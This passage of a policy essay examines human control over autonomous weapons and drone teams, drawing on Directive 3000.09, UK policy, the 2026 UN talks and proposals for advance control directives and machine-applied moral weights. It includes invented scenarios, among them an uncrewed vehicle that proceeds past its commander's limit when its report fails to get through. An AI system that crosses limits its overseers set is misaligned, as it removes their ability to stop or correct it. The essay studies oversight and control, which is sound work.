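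Choices about what a summary includes are the hardest problem to notice. The explanation in Khanna and colleagues' experiment showed five of the 20 actions the agent had examined in depth: the two best, the two worst and one from the middle. That kept it readable, but a bug that affected only the other 15 would not have appeared in it. The Minecraft tool logs changes and events instead of readings at fixed intervals, so it leaves out anything its designers did not count as an event. Condensing a log with a language model involves many more such choices, and the output may not list them.

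A summary can list what it left out and link each claim to a line in the log, so that a second reviewer can check it. We don't know whether reviewers would use those links. An exercise could test the whole process by setting one drone's clock 0.2 seconds fast, without telling anyone, and seeing whether the reviewers find the error or blame the launcher.

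## How much understanding do law and military rules require?

Investigators can judge whether an operator should have known better only if a rule sets out what the operator had to know, and few rules do so in any detail. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that these duties already apply to autonomous weapons, although no treaty deals specifically with them. Yet the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, when or where.

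Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack, even one already under way, if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The wording leaves open to whom this must become apparent. If a drone's camera records a school bus beside the target but nobody sees the picture, it is hard to say that anyone knew the bus was there. A force could then reduce its duties by watching less, though the duty to take feasible precautions should limit that.

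### American and British policy

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2023 version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and show the system's status. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

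The directive therefore requires a screen that a trained person can understand, but it does not set a minimum decision time or a required level of situation awareness for the operator. American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a deliberately flexible term and does not require manual control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the update for leaving key terms ambiguous and for still allowing waivers of the senior reviews that such weapons normally need.

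A separate manual, DoDM 5000.101 (2024), covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its definition of AI includes systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which is broad enough to cover targeting software such as Maven as well as drone teams. Operational tests would be a good place to measure what ordinary crews understand. But the results help operators only if someone tells them, and Patriot crews did not learn from their training that tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks.

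The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters", so an operator could meet the standard entirely before launch. The policy was still current in June 2026, when Charles Clover's *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), in the Financial Times, reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that forces need to be able to take the human out when necessary.

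### What the UN talks agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft called for a responsible chain of command; limits on targets, time, space, scale and the number of engagements; a guarantee that only a human can change the mission's parameters; and a way to deactivate the weapon. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the draft also banned any use in which people cannot anticipate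 and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. The draft called for the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after late changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and that important paragraphs were gone, so the July draft is an unreliable guide to the final wording. The best available description of the final text comes from the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting. He said the agreed text requires control and human judgment, and that its safety measures are based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood".

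That is the closest thing to an international standard of understanding, but his description leaves out who has to understand and when, though "anticipated effects" suggests before launch. Such a rule might be satisfied if an engineer understood the weapon in a laboratory, even if the operator did not understand it.

Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", but in the phrase that delegates used on the final day, "control and human judgment", it applies only to "judgment". In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. The drafting history suggests that they do create a new standard. In January, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the requirement from the part of the draft on existing law to the part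 on obligations specific to these weapons.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" in the group's working definition means a group that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the weapon makes the choice. An operator who sends drones against four trucks visible on the screen has chosen such a group. But if the operator sends them against any military truck in the valley, the drones choose which trucks to attack, and they fall under the definition.

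In November the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, but they left open whether it will be legally binding, and none of the wording agreed so far is. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Russia sees no need for new restrictions and wants each state to choose its own form of control.

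### Judgment before launch or control during the attack?

The American phrase "appropriate human judgment" and the competing phrase "meaningful human control" differ mainly in what they require after launch. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with making "meaningful human control" central to the debate. Article 36 wanted such control over individual attacks, not just over the decision to deploy a weapon.

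There is no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues draw four common elements from earlier reviews. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to understand what they see. The weapon must be predictable and well tested, and someone must be accountable for it throughout its life.

Suppose a commander sends ten drones to hunt radars for two hours inside a marked area. The commander has studied the test results, chosen the area and confirmed that no civilian radars operate there. These steps could well count as appropriate judgment, even if the commander is asleep when the drones attack. Under the four elements, someone must also be able to follow the attacks and stop one in time.

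Not everyone who accepts the word "control" demands that much. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks asked delegates in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. British policy allows this. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, treats users' "functional understanding" as a key component of meaningful control. That presumably means knowing what the weapon will do in given conditions, without reading its code. A person can learn much of this in training.

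### Must a person approve each attack?

The philosopher Peter Asaro set a demanding standard in 2012, quoted in *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023). It requires the person who verifies a target and starts an attack to have time to deliberate, be well trained and informed, and be accountable for the result. The best argument for having a person approve every attack is that they may notice something nobody thought to include in the software.

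An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, uses Ukraine as an example to argue that the volume and speed of targeting can reduce human approval to a formality. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. The software does not fire weapons, and people still validate the targets, but the article warns that exhausted staff may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they have no real chance to re-examine.

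As with the strikes on Iran, the total alone doesn't prove this, since ten people working full time could spend two minutes checking every asset. But targets come in bursts, and the article reports that frontline units have only 50–60% of the people they should have. It criticises the wider debate for lacking evidence, but gives no figures for how long Ukrainian reviewers spend on a target or how many they reject.

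Ukrainian officials reply that Avengers filters information for people and does not replace their judgement. The article proposes requiring a short statement for each type of mission that explains where humans sit in the process, why, and what risks that creates. It would reserve individual approval for slower decisions with high stakes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine, even if that person had no practical chance to object.

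A force could also attack only as many targets as its reviewers can properly check, for example 200 a day, in line with the July draft's limit on the number of engagements. That would keep approval meaningful, but a country fighting for survival may not accept the military disadvantage.

Supporters of individual approval would need to show that reviewers working at wartime speed reject wrong targets. Hiding known civilian sites in an exercise's target list, as suggested earlier for command staffs, would test this.

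### Is a veto enough?

Requiring a person to approve every shot is hardest to justify during a mass drone attack. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevents. It notes that Directive 3000.09 permits supervised weapons of this kind for urgent defence. Schwencke (2026) calls the preference for a human on the loop "more than a normative one" in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*.

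The argument is strong where nearly everything approaching is a hostile, uncrewed machine, but weaker where friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace, as they did near Patriot batteries in 2003.

A veto also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. Researchers could measure this in an exercise by secretly making one drone choose a wrong target and recording how often the operator's stop order comes before the drone reaches it.

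### Deciding in advance

Jamming can leave operators unable to approve or veto actions when it matters most, which is the best argument for setting the limits beforehand. Two proposals share the name "meaningful human command". Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to machines. In mission command, subordinates are given a purpose and limits, and they work out how to achieve the purpose. Devitt's earlier proposal contains the more specific tool, the advance control directive.

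Devitt borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would want if they later became unable to decide. A commander would work with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators to write down what a machine team may do when no human can intervene. They would first watch the team in simulation at a speed people can follow. An exchange of targets that takes two seconds in flight could take a minute on the screen. The commander who signs would need to know the system intimately, including its plays, its backups and the conditions that make it stop.

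Devitt offers a method, without setting legal limits or endorsing any particular weapon. A directive for six drones might look like this:

| Subject | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop rocket launchers in a wood from firing on a town |
| Place and time | A marked area of 3 km by 2 km, from 02:00 to 02:40 |
| Targets | Two listed types of launcher; no people or other vehicles |
| Identification | Two drones with different sensors must each report at least 95% confidence |
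| Left to the team | Which drone searches, which attacks and in what order |
| Limits | At most three attacks, and none within 300 m of the village road |
| Lost radio link | Start no new attack; return after 60 seconds |
| Changes | Only the commander may widen the area, time or target list |
| Record | Log each identification and decision, and send the log when the link allows |

These entries limit far more than location. By contrast, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which fully autonomous drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. People launching such drones would know where the attack would happen but almost nothing about what it would hit.

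#### When the situation changes after launch

Suppose that at 02:15 two buses carrying patients leave the village road to escape shelling and stop under the trees, 80 m from a launcher. The planners expected civilians only on the road, 600 m away. Two drones identify the launcher with 97% confidence. The target, place and time are all on the list, so the directive permits an attack that might kill everyone on the buses.

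The ICRC's proposal to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, would not prevent this, because a rocket launcher remains a military target even if buses stop near it. The proposal would help if the target itself had changed, as when a bus that carried soldiers returns to civilian service.

The commander could add a rule against attacking when any unlisted vehicle is within 200 m of the target. That would protect the patients if the software detects the buses under the trees. But an enemy who learned the rule could park a farm truck beside every launcher and keep firing on the town. Somebody has to decide before launch whether to include the rule, without knowing which of these risks will arise.

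A person who approved each attack might not do better. If the picture sent for approval covers only 50 m around the launcher, it doesn't show the buses. To see them, the operator would need a wider view and a reason to look at it.

The fictional mission in Hepworth and colleagues' chapter shows a different problem. An uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital has been told by its commander to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, but the vehicle's report fails to get through, and it goes ahead. The commander approves the detour after the vehicle has already completed part of it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative within the commander's intent.

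That seems right for an ambulance. An armed drone that behaved the same way would cross a limit because nobody answered, and later approval could not undo an attack. This would also conflict with Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon that can't stay within its intended limits must stop or get further input. A directive for weapons therefore needs to separate limits the team may stretch, such as flying time, from those it may never cross, such as the target list.

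The medical comparison is also weak because the people on the buses, unlike patients who write their own instructions, never accepted the risk that those instructions would turn out badly for them. Signing a directive can also become a formality, just as clicking to approve can. Devitt expects senior leaders to rely on a summary of the directive, so they may not know about the rule for the village road.

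Supporters of advance control could test understanding by asking the commander who signed off to predict what the team would do in 20 unfamiliar situations, then comparing the predictions with simulation results. A commander who predicted 19 correctly but missed one involving buses would still have a dangerous gap in understanding.

### Giving machines moral limits

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, would let the machine weigh some of these risks during the attack. A commission he chaired in 2014 concluded that autonomous weapons could not be programmed to obey the laws of war in ground operations. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave on 3 June 2026, he says that advances in AI have changed his mind.

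Under Omand's proposal, human commanders would decide how heavily to weigh factors such as military effect, civilian harm and confidence in the intelligence, and the machine would apply those weights when there is no time for a person to decide. He doesn't claim that machines can be moral agents. His example is a warship with only seconds to respond to a swarm. He argues that a log of the weights would be easier to examine than a decision a person made in three seconds under fire, and that the commander who set them would be accountable. He gave more detail to the Guardian in Milmo and Down's *Future AI weapons such as drones should have moral code, says former UK spy chief* (2026). According to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian account of the interview, the system would use six variables, and for each operation people could adjust settings such as the expected percentage of civilians around a target.

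Omand gives no formula, but a simple invented one shows what a commander would have to understand. Suppose the machine may attack when

military value × confidence > weight × expected civilian casualties

With a military value of 8, a confidence of 0.9 and a weight of 4, the machine may attack if expected civilian casualties are below (8 × 0.9) / 4 = 1.8. A weight of 8 halves the limit to 0.9. A commander who enters a weight of 4 has therefore approved an attack with 1.5 expected civilian casualties, perhaps without realising it.

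In the wood, the weight might make no difference. If the planners told the system to expect no civilians there and it fails to detect the buses, it will calculate zero expected casualties and allow the attack whatever weight the commander chose. The log would correctly record the commander's choice, but the casualty estimate beside it would be wrong.

Chris Cole, director of Drone Wars UK, told the Guardian that AI only processes data and cannot judge whether a loss of life is proportionate. Omand answers that people already make such judgements as weighted trade-offs. He expects machines to make fewer errors, but his essay includes no test results to support this. He has also held senior roles in defence companies, which is another reason to ask for those results.

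A useful test would have commanders predict, from a set of weights, which attacks would go ahead in a series of situations. It would also need to show that the weights determine the machine's decisions. If a neural network only approximates them, the log may contain a clear moral rule that the machine did not follow.
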